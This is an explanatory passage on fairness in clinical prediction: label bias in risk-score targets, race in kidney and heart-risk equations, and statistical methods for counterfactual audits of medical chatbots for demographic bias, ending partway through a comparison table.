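A developer with nothing but insurance claims can still reduce the harm by leaving out some inputs. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove when this works. Let Y be the patient's need, Y′ the recorded cost, X the inputs already in the model, and Z one more input. Among patients with the same X, suppose Z rises with cost but falls with need, or has no relation to need. Then adding Z improves the prediction of cost and makes the prediction of need worse. (The proof assumes that the predictions change linearly with Z.)

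For example, suppose two patients have the same diagnoses, but one spent $12,000 on care last year and the other spent $6,000 because she lives far from a clinic. Past spending predicts future spending well. But if the two are equally ill, it adds error to the estimate of need, and if the second patient is sicker for lack of care, it suggests she needs less care than the first when she needs more.

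Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on a synthetic version of the 2019 data. One model used all 150 inputs to predict cost. The other used 128 inputs about current health and left out past costs and demographic details. At every programme size, the smaller model found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases, and it enrolled more Black patients. But a developer who has no measure of need can't be sure how an input relates to it, though even a small sample with a good measure would help.

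### Diagnoses are a proxy too

Counting chronic conditions is better than counting dollars, but a condition gets into the record only after someone diagnoses it. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the true gap at the 97th percentile was larger than the recorded 4.8 versus 3.8 conditions, and a model trained on diagnoses will reproduce part of the error.

*The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) measured how much medical records miss. It used data from UK Biobank, a research project that tested every participant's blood when they joined, whether or not a doctor saw a reason to. Among 186,449 people, it identified those with blood values in the range for any of three diseases and checked whether their medical records contained a diagnosis or treatment.

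| | Diabetes | Chronic kidney disease | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with disease-range values but no record | 19% | 32% | 62% |
| Share of those with a record within five years | 81% | 55% | 31% |

A single abnormal value is not a diagnosis, and some of these people had normal values when tested again. Still, among people without a record, models trained on recorded diagnoses found about a quarter fewer cases than models trained on the blood tests.

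The errors also differed by disease. Anaemia was more likely to be recorded over five years in non-white participants, by 14 percentage points, and in people from the most deprived areas, by 11 points. Diabetes was recognised more slowly in non-white participants after adjustment for other characteristics. A developer therefore can't assume that diagnoses always understate illness in the disadvantaged group, or apply one correction to every disease.

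Restricting the data to patients who had a definitive test creates a different problem, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes for heart disease. If doctors order further tests for patients with a normal heart tracing only when something else is alarming, such as severe chest pain, the tested patients with normal tracings will be unusually ill. A model given only the tracings may then treat a normal one as a warning sign.

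*Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (2026) presents a statistical correction that estimates how many diagnoses patients would receive if doctors tested them as often as a reference group. In its study of kidney disease, the odds of a urine test within six months were about ten times as high for people with diabetes as for people without it. For patients without diabetes, the correction reduced the ratio of observed to predicted cases from 1.55 to 1.01. But the method relies on a model of how doctors choose whom to test, and errors in that model will carry over into the corrected score.

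### How to test a target

Developers should first write down what the advice should track, without mentioning the data. They could write "patients whose illness would improve most with a nurse's help" instead of "high-risk patients," which is not a usable answer. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* has developers ask whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs, and they can't answer that until they have named the need. They should also note who suffers if the score is too high. *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* (2026) describes intensive care scores that predicted too many deaths among Black and Hispanic patients. If a hospital uses such a score to ration treatment in a crisis, patients whose risk is overestimated can be denied care.

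The second step is to find a measure of need that is not biased in the same way as the target. The number of appointments would be a poor check on cost, because both depend on access to care. Blood tests on a random sample from each group would be much better. The sample can be fairly small. If HbA1c readings near the threshold have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about 100 patients in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 points.

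Third, compare the groups at equal scores, especially near the threshold, on both the recorded target and the independent measure. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *RISED*, argue that standard parity checks could not have flagged the 2019 score, and propose comparing predictions with an independent measure of need before a hospital starts using a system. The two comparisons together help to locate the fault:

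| Recorded target at equal scores | Independent measure at equal scores | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Same in both groups | Same in both groups | Keep the target |
| Same in both groups | Different | Change the target |
| Different | Different | Check the inputs and the model's fit, then repeat the test |
| Different | Same in both groups | Do not "correct" the score to fit the target, since it already tracks need |

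A developer who changes the target should repeat the test with a measure that the new model did not learn from. For example, a model trained to predict diagnoses should be checked against blood tests, because later diagnoses would have the same omissions as those in the training data. For anaemia, Jeong and colleagues found that the model that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at identifying people whose haemoglobin was already low.

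## Deciding whether a risk score should use race

Race was the only feature left undecided in the sample similarity standard for statins. A designer who has checked the inputs and the training target can now decide whether to use it. The choice may still be hard, because groups can differ in risk even when every reading is accurate and the target is right.

Suppose 1,000 patients have the same age, blood pressure and cholesterol. 800 are white and have a 7% ten-year risk of heart disease, and 200 are Black and have a 9% risk. A race-aware equation can give each group its correct risk. A race-free equation has to give all 1,000 patients the same risk, which is at best the average, 7.4%. If doctors recommend statins at a risk of 7.5% or higher, they will recommend them only to the Black patients if they use the race-aware equation, and to nobody if they use the race-free one.

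The race-aware equation is calibrated within each group, but it gives Black and white patients with identical readings different scores. The race-free equation gives them the same score, which is 1.6 points too low for the Black patients and 0.4 points too high for the white patients. The error is larger for the smaller group because the average lies closer to the majority's risk. As with HbA1c, the similarity metric determines which equation breaches treatment parity. The race-aware equation breaches it if patients with the same readings count as alike, and the race-free equation breaches it if patients with the same risk do. Under the race-free equation, a Black patient with a 9% risk gets no statin, while a white patient with slightly worse readings and an 8% risk gets one.

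American medicine has faced this choice for kidney disease and heart disease, and both times it replaced a race-aware equation with a race-free one.

### Kidney function

Doctors assess kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of blood the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. Measuring GFR directly is slow, so laboratories estimate it (eGFR) from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly.

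The first widely used equation, from 1999, eventually raised the estimate by 21% for Black patients, and its 2009 successor raised it by 16%. Earlier studies had found that Black participants had more creatinine in their blood, on average, than other people with the same measured GFR. The developers of the first equation attributed this to greater muscle mass. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) calls that explanation a misconception without evidence.

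A new equation left race out in 2021. *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* gives it in full:

eGFR = 142 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 (if female)

Scr is creatinine in milligrams per decilitre. κ is 0.9 for men and 0.7 for women, and α is −0.302 for men and −0.241 for women. A man of 50 with a creatinine of 3.6 has an Scr/κ of 4, so the first bracket equals 1 and his eGFR is 142 × 4^−1.2 × 0.9938^50, or 19.7. The 2009 equation would have given him 18.6 if he was white and 21.5 if he was Black.

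That difference mattered because US patients who are not yet on dialysis start to earn waiting time for a kidney transplant when their eGFR falls to 20. Under the 2009 equation, the white man already qualified, but the Black man, with the same blood test result, had to wait until his creatinine rose to about 3.8.

The new equation is not more accurate for everyone, however. Inker and colleagues (2021), in *New creatinine- and cystatin C-based equations to estimate GFR without race*, compared both equations with measured GFR in 4,050 people, of whom 14.3% were Black. These are the median errors, in millilitres per minute:

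| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, race-aware | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, race-free | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

For Black participants, the error stayed the same size and changed direction. For everyone else, it grew. The difference between the groups more than doubled, from 3.2 to 7.5, so by the standard of calibration within groups the change was a step backwards. (The medians cover people at all levels of kidney function, so they don't show how large the errors are near 20.)

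The best argument for the change is that overestimating kidney function does different harm from underestimating it. An overestimate can delay a referral or a transplant, while an underestimate brings them forward. But an underestimate can also lead to a needless diagnosis or too small a dose of a drug that the kidneys clear. Inker and colleagues projected that the new creatinine equation would raise the estimated share of Black adults with chronic kidney disease and leave the share among other adults similar or lower. According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, the US task force that recommended the equation considered six criteria, including agreement with measured GFR and the consequences for care.

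By contrast, the federation of European laboratories still supports the 2009 equation, but without separate values for Black patients, as the review *CYSTATIN C* explains. Other patients therefore keep the more accurate estimate, while a Black patient's estimate is about 14% lower than it would be with the race multiplier.

In the United States, the transplant network banned race-inclusive formulas for estimating kidney function in July 2022. From January 2023, it also let hospitals backdate a Black patient's waiting time to the day when a race-free formula would have given 20 or less but the old formula gave more than 20, according to SRTR (2024), the registry that tracks transplants. HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* reports on a study of 181,314 candidates, of whom 21,119 had received extra waiting time by June 2025, with a median of 1.7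 years. The American Kidney Fund puts the effect at about five more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black patients. Donated kidneys are scarce, so some other candidates presumably waited longer.

The correction reached only patients whose old blood tests the hospital could find. At one large centre in Chicago, Obayemi and colleagues identified 274 Black patients who might have been owed time. Of these, 109 received an average of 2.7 years each. Another 104 received none because their records had no qualifying result.

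### Heart disease

In 2013, US guidelines adopted the pooled cohort equations, which estimate the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke with separate formulas for Black and white patients. In 2023, the American Heart Association released the PREVENT equations, which drop race and add kidney function. A fuller version can also use an index of neighbourhood deprivation, HbA1c and a urine test for kidney damage. The US cholesterol guideline of March 2026 replaced the pooled cohort equations with PREVENT.

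The older pooled cohort equations used race but were still poorly calibrated. *Performance of the American Heart Association’s PREVENT Equations* (Yan, Bacong and colleagues, 2025) followed 361,778 primary care patients in Northern California for an average of eight years. In those aged 40 to 79, the pooled cohort equations substantially overestimated risk in every racial group, and PREVENT's estimates were more accurate in every group. But PREVENT was also built on newer and much larger data, so the comparison can't show whether adding race would improve it further.

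PREVENT's remaining errors differ between groups. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander* (Au, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 542,848 people in Southern California, none Black or Hispanic. The table covers all cardiovascular disease, including heart failure. Its figures are the slope of observed against predicted risk for Yan and colleagues, and observed risk divided by predicted risk for Au and colleagues. A figure above 1 means the equation predicted too little risk, and a figure below 1 means it predicted too much.

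| Group | Yan and colleagues, basic version | Au and colleagues, basic version | Au and colleagues, fuller version |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1.18 | 1.19 | 1.59 |
| Black | 1.16 | – | – |
| Hispanic | 1.02 | – | – |
| Asian, all | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.04 |
| Chinese | 0.73 | 0.78 | 1.01 |
| Filipino | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.10 |
| Japanese | 0.85 | 0.81 | 1.02 |
| Korean | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| Vietnamese | 0.86 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
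| Indian (Yan) or South Asian (Au) | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.19 |

Adding "Asian" to the equation would be a crude remedy. A correction based on the average for all Asian patients would still leave Chinese patients' scores too high. In the northern data, Indian patients' scores were already about right, so the correction would make them too low.

Statin advice depends only on the risk of heart attack and stroke. Yan and colleagues found a slope of 1.21 for Black patients and 1.08 for white patients for that outcome. If the error is the same proportion at every level of risk, a score of 4.5% means a true risk of about 5.4% for a Black patient and 4.9% for a white patient. The guideline recommends a statin at 5% or higher, so the Black patient misses a recommendation that his true risk justifies. Both studies left out many people with incomplete records, including nearly half of those otherwise eligible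 in the northern study, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

*Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines* (Diao, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) used survey data on 24,199 adults to estimate who gained and who lost. The 2026 guideline has a firm recommendation at 5% and a weaker one from 3%, and the weaker one also covers many people under 60 with a high 30-year risk. The table shows how the share of adults who take a statin or qualify for one has changed since the 2018 guideline.

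| Group | Firm recommendation only | Weaker recommendation included |
|---|---|---|
| White | −1.5 points | +12.5 points |
| Black | −4.3 points | +6.2 points |
| Hispanic | −1.1 points | +12.1 points |
| Asian | −0.9 points | +11.0 points |
| All adults | −3.0 million people | +20.8 million people |

Black adults lost the most under the firm recommendation and gained the least when the weaker one was included. Diao and colleagues think the removal of race is the likely reason, but removing race can't explain most of the fall in risk scores. In an earlier study by Diao, Shi and colleagues, *Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility*, PREVENT's estimates were about 0.41 times the old ones for Black adults and 0.43 times for adults overall, so nearly all of the fall was common to everyone.

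Losing a statin recommendation does not harm a patient whose old risk score was too high. But the slope of 1.21 for Black patients suggests that the new score is sometimes too low for them, and they were already less likely than white patients at similar risk to receive statins.

### How often race changes the advice

*A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much patients would gain if risk scores for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer included race again. These calibration figures don't show that gain.

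They set the benefit of treating someone who has or will get the disease at 1, and the cost of treating anyone at c. Treating a patient with risk r then has an expected value of:

r(1 − c) + (1 − r)(−c) = r − c

Treatment is worthwhile if r is greater than c, so a sensible threshold t equals c. A patient at the threshold neither gains nor loses from treatment. A patient who gets the wrong decision loses the difference between r and t. In the opening example, each Black patient who misses a statin loses 0.09 − 0.075, or 0.015. Across 100 such patients, the loss equals the benefit of treating 1.5 people who would otherwise fall ill.

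The researchers took established race-aware equations as correct and applied them to people in national health data and a lung screening trial. They then produced race-free scores by averaging each person's predictions across races, weighted by how common each race was among people with the same other characteristics. (The 7.4% in the opening example is such an average.)

| | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Lung cancer |
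|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Statin | Preventive drugs | CT scan |
| Threshold | 7.5% | 1.67% | 2% |
| People with the same advice under both scores | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| Value of the race-free score, per 10,000 people | 388 | 11 | 158 |
| Extra value from using race, per 10,000 people | 2.0 | 0.49 | 1.76 |

Removing race badly miscalibrated the scores. Without it, they underestimated the risk of heart disease and lung cancer in Black people and overestimated the risk of breast and lung cancer in Asian people. Yet putting race back had only a tiny benefit, no more than 17 per 10,000 for any racial group and any of the diseases.

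Using race in the score changes the advice only for patients near the threshold, and the advice matters least for them. For heart disease, 2% of people got different advice. The total gain was 2 per 10,000, so these people's risks were on average only about one percentage point from the threshold (0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002).

*Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern, even though the errors there were larger. Among Asian adults with a 1% risk according to the score without race, about 2% had diabetes. Including race changed the screening advice for 16% of Asian adults. If a screening visit costs $100, using race was worth about $7.70 per Asian adult and $1.50 per adult overall.

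The argument fails when treatment is scarce, because supply then sets the threshold. Suppose there are only enough statins for people who score above 12%, although anyone above 7.5% would benefit. A Black patient with a true risk of 14% and a race-free score of 11% gets no statin and loses 0.065, more than four times the loss in the opening example. In this scenario, Coots and colleagues found that using race raised the value of the score for Black patients by about 80 per 10,000, from 533. Some of that gain comes from moving Black patients ahead of Hispanic, Asian and white patients at lower risk. Kidney transplants are rationed in this way, so an error in an eGFR near 20 can harm a patient far more than a similar error in a statin score.

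### Assumptions behind the small gain

Coots and colleagues assume that the race-aware scores are accurate. Yan and colleagues found that the heart disease score overestimates risk in every group, so the true gain from using it could be smaller than 2 per 10,000, or negative. The recorded outcomes may also understate one group's illness, as medical costs did, and a race-aware score could then make the bias worse.

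Other assumptions in the calculation could understate the gain from using race. It assumes that everyone benefits equally from treatment, but if a disease is harder to treat late in one group, missing it early harms that group more. It also uses a single threshold, whereas the 2026 cholesterol guideline has several, so using race could change the advice at more points. And a guideline's threshold may not be the risk at which the benefits of treatment equal its downsides. If the benefits of a statin outweigh its downsides from a risk of 4%, a patient wrongly placed just below 7.5% loses 0.035 rather than almost nothing.

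Finally, a small average can add up to a large total. Across 100 million adults, an average of 2 per 10,000 is equivalent to the benefit of treating 20,000 people who would otherwise fall ill.

### The dispute over race correction

Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones made the best-known case against race correction in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2020), using examples from many branches of medicine. They asked doctors to check whether good evidence supports a correction, whether a plausible mechanism explains it, and whether it would reduce or worsen inequity. Other critics add that a race term teaches doctors to see race as a biological cause, can stigmatise patients and may reduce their trust. The value calculated by Coots and colleagues excludes these harms, which could easily outweigh a gain of 2 per 10,000.

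Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2023) defend the use of race from the patient's point of view in *Using measures of race to make clinical predictions*. If two groups of patients have the same readings but different risks, a doctor who knows which group each patient belongs to can choose the best treatment for each group, instead of one treatment for both. In the opening example, knowing race helps the Black patients without making the white patients worse off. On this view, leaving out a useful predictor harms some patients to make the equation look fair. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) add that a race term can make up for poorer data about one group.

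The reasoning of Manski and colleagues is correct if the equation gives each group its true risk, but a fitted equation may not do this. *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) shows that adding group information can improve predictions overall but make them worse for some of the people who supplied it. In data on sleep apnoea, adding sex and age group cut the overall error rate from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised it from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30.

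This can happen because a simple model adds a fixed amount for each characteristic. If young people and women both tend to have a higher risk, the model will give young women the highest scores, even if their risk is low. The model can also apply the same slope to everyone, even when a blood test predicts illness more strongly in one group than in another.

The researchers propose two conditions that any use of group information should meet:

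- Each group's predictions are at least as accurate as those from a model without the group information.
- No group would get more accurate predictions by reporting that it was a different group.

Testing the first condition takes only one additional model. With ordinary logistic regression, at least one group was significantly worse off in four of the six medical datasets examined. In a model predicting deaths among 2,066 patients with acute kidney injury, adding sex and race reduced errors overall but increased them by two to three percentage points for Black men and for men who were neither Black nor white. The test set had only about 410 patients, so the size of these effects is uncertain. Still, a designer can't assume that a score that uses race helps the group it is meant to help.

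### Replacing race with what it stands for

Race predicts risk because it is correlated with other factors, such as poverty, exposure to racism, diet or particular genes, not because it changes how a kidney filters blood. A designer who can measure the relevant factor may get calibrated scores without using race, while giving identical scores to patients with identical readings.

Kidney function is the most successful case so far. The kidneys filter both creatinine and the protein cystatin C, but the blood level of cystatin C depends much less on muscle. Inker and colleagues found that a race-free equation using both substances was more accurate than one using either alone, with smaller differences between Black participants and others. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a meta-analysis, found that equations of this kind had the same average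 bias in both groups, 1.8 millilitres per minute, although the figure for Black participants was very imprecise. Genetic ancestry was less useful. *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD* (Hsu and colleagues, 2021) found that ancestry worked about as well as race in estimates from creatinine, and that estimates from cystatin C needed neither.

The results for social conditions are less encouraging. In the diabetes study, Coots and colleagues added income, health insurance, food security, waist size and family history to the race-free score, and it was still miscalibrated by race. The fuller version of PREVENT includes neighbourhood deprivation. Au and colleagues found that it corrected the overestimate for Asian patients, but it did so by lowering everyone's scores, which made the underestimate for white patients much worse. The ratio between the two groups' figures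 grew from 1.40 to 1.52. This was a weak test, because most patients had no HbA1c or urine result, and a neighbourhood average is a poor guide to one person's income. Au and colleagues cite another study in which data on individuals' own circumstances improved calibration for Black and white patients.

Any variable that replaces race must also be added to the similarity standard. If a deprivation index raises a patient's score, two people with the same blood pressure and cholesterol will get different advice because of where they live. The designer has to be willing to defend that difference on clinical grounds, because otherwise the index is only a less accurate way of using race.

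### Questions to ask in order

1. **Does race change any decisions?** Train the score with race and without it on the same data, and count the patients in each group who cross a threshold. Retrain the race-free version instead of just deleting the race term, since the other inputs can take over some of its work. If almost nobody crosses, leave race out.

2. **For whom does it change them?** List who gains and who loses a recommendation, using groups as narrow as the data allow, such as Chinese and Indian patients instead of Asian patients. Then check that each group gets more accurate predictions with race than without it. If a group does not, the designer has no good reason to use race for that group.

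3. **By how much are those patients better off?** Multiply the number of changed decisions by the average distance between the patients' true risk and the point of indifference. Estimate the true risk from outcomes that the score did not learn from. If treatment is scarce, measure from the point where it starts to be worthwhile, not from the cut-off that supply imposes, and subtract the losses of the patients who are displaced.

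4. **Is there a better variable?** Ask what race is standing in for and whether a test could measure it, at least for patients near the threshold. A cystatin C test for everyone whose eGFR is close to 20 would be much cheaper than one for every patient. If no such variable exists and the gain is large, there is a reasonable case for using race, within whatever limits the law sets.

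## Testing whether a chatbot gives matched patients the same advice

A chatbot can infer a patient's group from an ordinary message, so the practical way to check its treatment parity is a counterfactual audit. An auditor gives the chatbot the same case several times, changing only the patient's stated or implied group, and compares the advice.

Such audits are cheap. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, collected 58,080 answers and paid commercial providers less than $15. But small design mistakes can produce a false finding of bias or hide a real one.

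### Writing the cases

A clinician should first confirm that the right advice in each case doesn't depend on the patient's group. Clinicians wrote the cases for *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) from textbooks and guidelines, so that men and women with the same findings should get the same initial work-up.

The test should include some close calls, because a chatbot will probably give everyone the same advice when the answer is obvious. Young and Matthews tested 17 configurations (each a model with particular settings) on 50 pain cases written by a clinician. Nine offered white men an opioid at least 95% of the time, so they could hardly have offered one more often to anyone else.

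The case also must not state the answer the model is asked to give. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating in the case and then asked four models to rate the pain. The models copied the patient's number in 61% to 100% of their answers, so the pilot could not have revealed bias in how they judged pain.

Adding cases usually helps more than repeating the same few. An auditor who uses six cases might find that the chatbot favours white patients in all six. If each case were equally likely to favour either group, all six would favour the same group 2 × (1/2)^6 of the time, or about 3%. That is the strongest result six cases can give, and it would not remain significant after the correction for multiple comparisons described below.

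### Changing only the group

The simplest way to indicate a patient's demographic group is with a label, such as "a 38-year-old Black woman". But companies train chatbots to be careful when a user mentions race, so a label may produce more guarded answers than the indirect clues in ordinary messages would.

Names are more realistic, but they also suggest age, class and region. Young and Matthews therefore used at least two names for each group. One model, Gemma 3, rated pain slightly higher for every other group than for white men. Most of the difference came from one name. The model gave Greg Baker an average of 7.67 out of 10, the lowest of all sixteen names, while the other white man, Todd Walsh, got 7.77, within the range of the other groups. An auditor who had used only Greg Baker might have reported a bias against white men. (The differences between names are small, and Young and Matthews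 did not test them formally.)

The third method is to change how the patient writes, for example by using a dialect, spelling mistakes or non-native English. Young and Matthews cite research in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone, and an audit of emergency triage in which a single sentence of stigmatising language led to less aggressive care. Rewriting a message is harder than swapping a name, because "my chest sort of hurts, I guess" may describe a milder symptom than "I have chest pain". A clinician should check that both versions contain the same medical facts. If the rewritten version still gets worse advice, the chatbot has a fault that affects everyone who writes that way, whatever their race.

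The matched questions must be identical except for the patient's group. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, describe a pilot in which a model's advice on controlled drugs changed in three of four cases when the patient became a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. They then found that they had reworded the question for the comparison patient at that step, so they could not attribute the change to the patient's group.

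Automatic changes can also produce nonsense. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added descriptions such as "a 45-year-old Black male" to exam questions, and their software used 45 when it found no age in a question's opening. They acknowledge that a case about a newborn could therefore begin by describing a 45-year-old.

The way a prompt leaves out a patient's race and sex can affect a model's answer. In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026) asked three models to assess 705 dental X-rays. One version of the prompt listed the patient's race and sex as "not stated", and another omitted those fields. Both versions gave the same information about the patient, but GPT-5.4 reported a different level of confidence in its diagnosis for 369 of the X-rays. An auditor should therefore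 compare groups with each other as well as with a patient of no stated group.

### Pairing the answers and asking again

The auditor next compares the two answers to each case. This is easy if the chatbot must answer yes or no. For free text, the auditor needs a rule for deciding when two answers mean the same thing. *Calibrated?* (2026) uses a second language model to judge answers to medical questions, with instructions to accept "heart attack" for "myocardial infarction".

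Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so two answers can differ even when the questions are identical. The noise floor is how often this happens. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured it with 16 invented cases, each of which required six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to admit the patient. They ran each case ten times and compared every pair of runs. Their main model changed its decision in 8.7% of these comparisons.

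The floor varied between decisions, from 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. The researchers had given the model no criteria for the second decision, so the question may have been too vague. Across six models, the overall floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, with no clear relation to a model's size or maker. Auditors therefore have to measure the floor for each decision on the system they are testing.

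Without a noise floor, the rate at which answers change when the same question is repeated, a study can't show how much the patient's details affected the advice. Purkayastha and colleagues found that six models changed 20.3% of their answers when a question included the patient's race and sex, but they compared each answer with only one answer to the original question. Some of those changes, perhaps most, could have happened if they had asked the original question again.

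Auditors can reduce the noise by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, which makes it choose the most likely next word. In tests by Bellibatlu and colleagues, this removed all disagreement between repeated answers in three of the four models they ran on their own computer. Repeated answers from a model running on a company's servers still differed in 2.3% of comparisons.

An audit at temperature zero tests a different system if the public version uses a higher temperature. Suppose the public version refers 10% of white patients and 40% of Black patients with the same symptoms. At temperature zero it would probably refer nobody, since "no referral" is the likelier answer for both groups, and the 30-point gap would disappear. If the rates were 49% and 51%, temperature zero could turn a two-point gap into a 100-point gap, with no white patients referred and every Black patient referred.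 Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend auditing with the settings that patients will get.

### What the noise floor can hide

Suppose 9% of a chatbot's answers change when the auditor repeats the question, and 10% change when the auditor swaps the patient's race. The true effect of race could be ten percentage points, even though the two rates differ by only one.

Let p be the chance that the chatbot refers a white patient with a given case, and q the chance that it refers a Black patient with the same case. The two answers differ if it refers one patient and not the other, so the flip rate is:

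p(1−q) + q(1−p)

The noise floor is 2p(1−p) for the white patient and 2q(1−q) for the Black patient. Subtracting the average of these two floors from the flip rate leaves:

flip rate − average noise floor = (q − p)²

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.01, so p and q differ by 0.1, or ten percentage points. For instance, the chatbot might never refer the white patient and refer the Black patient 10% of the time. Asking again would never change the advice the white patient gets, but it would change the Black patient's in 18% of comparisons (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). The average floor would then be 9% and the flip rate 10%, as above.

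The same figures could arise if race always changed the advice in one case in a hundred and had no effect in the other 99. A flip rate can't distinguish this from a ten-point shift in every case.

Measuring the floor for only one group is even riskier. If the chatbot refers the white patient half the time, that patient's floor is 50%. The flip rate is also 50%, however often the chatbot refers the Black patient, so the two figures would match even if it never referred Black patients.

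The solution is to count which way the answers differ. If race has no effect, the chatbot should refer only the white patient about as often as it refers only the Black patient. Suppose an auditor tries 100 cases like the first example and asks once about each patient. About ten pairs will get different answers, and in all ten the chatbot will refer only the Black patient. Without bias, ten differences would all go the same way only about 0.2% of the time. This calculation is the exact McNemar test, which Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend.

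Detecting smaller effects takes many more cases. If 10% of pairs differ, an auditor needs about 310 cases for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point shift, and nearly 2,000 for the same chance of detecting a two-point shift.

Counting directions can also miss differences, because opposite effects can cancel out. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, gave three Chinese models 19 cases and varied the patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance. In 11 cases, these details significantly changed how highly the models ranked the experts' preferred diagnosis, but mostly without consistently favouring one group. The researchers could detect this because they submitted each version of a case 25 times, which let them test every case separately.

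### Correcting for many comparisons and testing for equivalence

An audit of several groups, models and decisions quickly grows to hundreds of comparisons. Young and Matthews made 1,386. At the usual 5% significance level, up to about 69 would look significant by chance if no model had any bias. They found 25, and none remained significant after a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings.

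Since a small audit can miss real differences, the auditor should also test for equivalence. The auditor sets the largest acceptable difference in advance and claims equivalence only if the whole confidence interval (usually the 90% interval) lies within that margin. Suppose a chatbot offers opioids to Black patients one percentage point less often than to white patients, with an interval from six points less often to four points more often. The audit has shown equivalence if the margin was ten points, but not if it was five.

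The margin is a medical judgement and belongs in the written similarity standard. A ten-point margin would allow a chatbot to refuse opioids to ten more patients per hundred in one group than in the other, which many doctors would consider far too many.

### What the main audits found

Omar, Soffer and colleagues report one of the largest audits in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 versions of the patient's background, and found worrying differences across more than 1.7 million answers. Mount Sinai, the researchers' own institution, says in its summary *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) that the models recommended scans such as CT and MRI more often for patients with high incomes, and more often advised no further tests for those with low incomes. Saravi and colleagues report that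 the models also directed patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ more often towards invasive procedures or mental health assessments.

*Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested ten models on 100 cases of stomach and bowel problems. The odds that a model recommended a mental health assessment were 1.49 times as high for low-income patients as for patients with no stated background, and 1.63 times as high for homeless Black patients. If 20% of patients with no stated background got this advice, an odds ratio of 1.49 would mean that about 27% of low-income patients got it.

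Young and Matthews reached a more reassuring conclusion in November 2026. They tested 24 configurations of 17 models, including Beam, an open-weight model released in October 2026. On the 50 clinician-written cases, every difference in pain ratings between white men and another group was equivalent to zero within half a point on a ten-point scale. The commercial models were small ones from 2025 (GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), so the results may not apply to the most capable chatbots.

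The evidence on opioids was weaker. In a first study with only six cases, the confidence intervals for the difference from white men extended from 25 percentage points lower to 20 points higher. With the 50 cases, Young and Matthews compared seven groups with white men in each configuration, once using labels and once using names. This gave 238 differences in how often the models offered an opioid. The researchers could show equivalence within ten points for 229 of these differences, but within five points for only 170.

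Six differences remained significant when the correction for multiple comparisons was applied within each configuration instead of across the whole study. All six were higher pain ratings or more opioid offers for Black patients than for white men. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered opioids to Black men about ten percentage points more often than to white men. Doctors, by contrast, have tended to undertreat Black patients' pain, though offering more opioids is not always better care.

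Saravi and colleagues found small differences in dental advice between patient groups. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 twelve versions of each X-ray and collected 25,380 assessments. GPT-5.4 recommended more invasive treatment for Hispanic patients than for white patients, by an average of 0.052 on a five-step scale. Claude gave Black patients a worse outlook, by 0.055 on another five-step scale.

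The models' answers were in whole steps, so an average difference of 0.052 is equivalent to about five in every hundred Hispanic patients getting treatment one step more invasive than white patients, such as a root canal instead of a filling. The other 95 would get the same advice as white patients.

### Why the results differ

| | Omar and colleagues | Young and Matthews | Saravi and colleagues |
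|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 emergencies | 56 patients in pain | 705 dental X-rays |
| What they changed | Race, income, housing, sexuality and others | Race and sex | Race and sex |
| How they indicated the group | Labels | Labels and names | Labels |
| Advice compared | Urgency, tests, treatment, mental health | Pain rating, opioids | Diagnosis, treatment, outlook and others |

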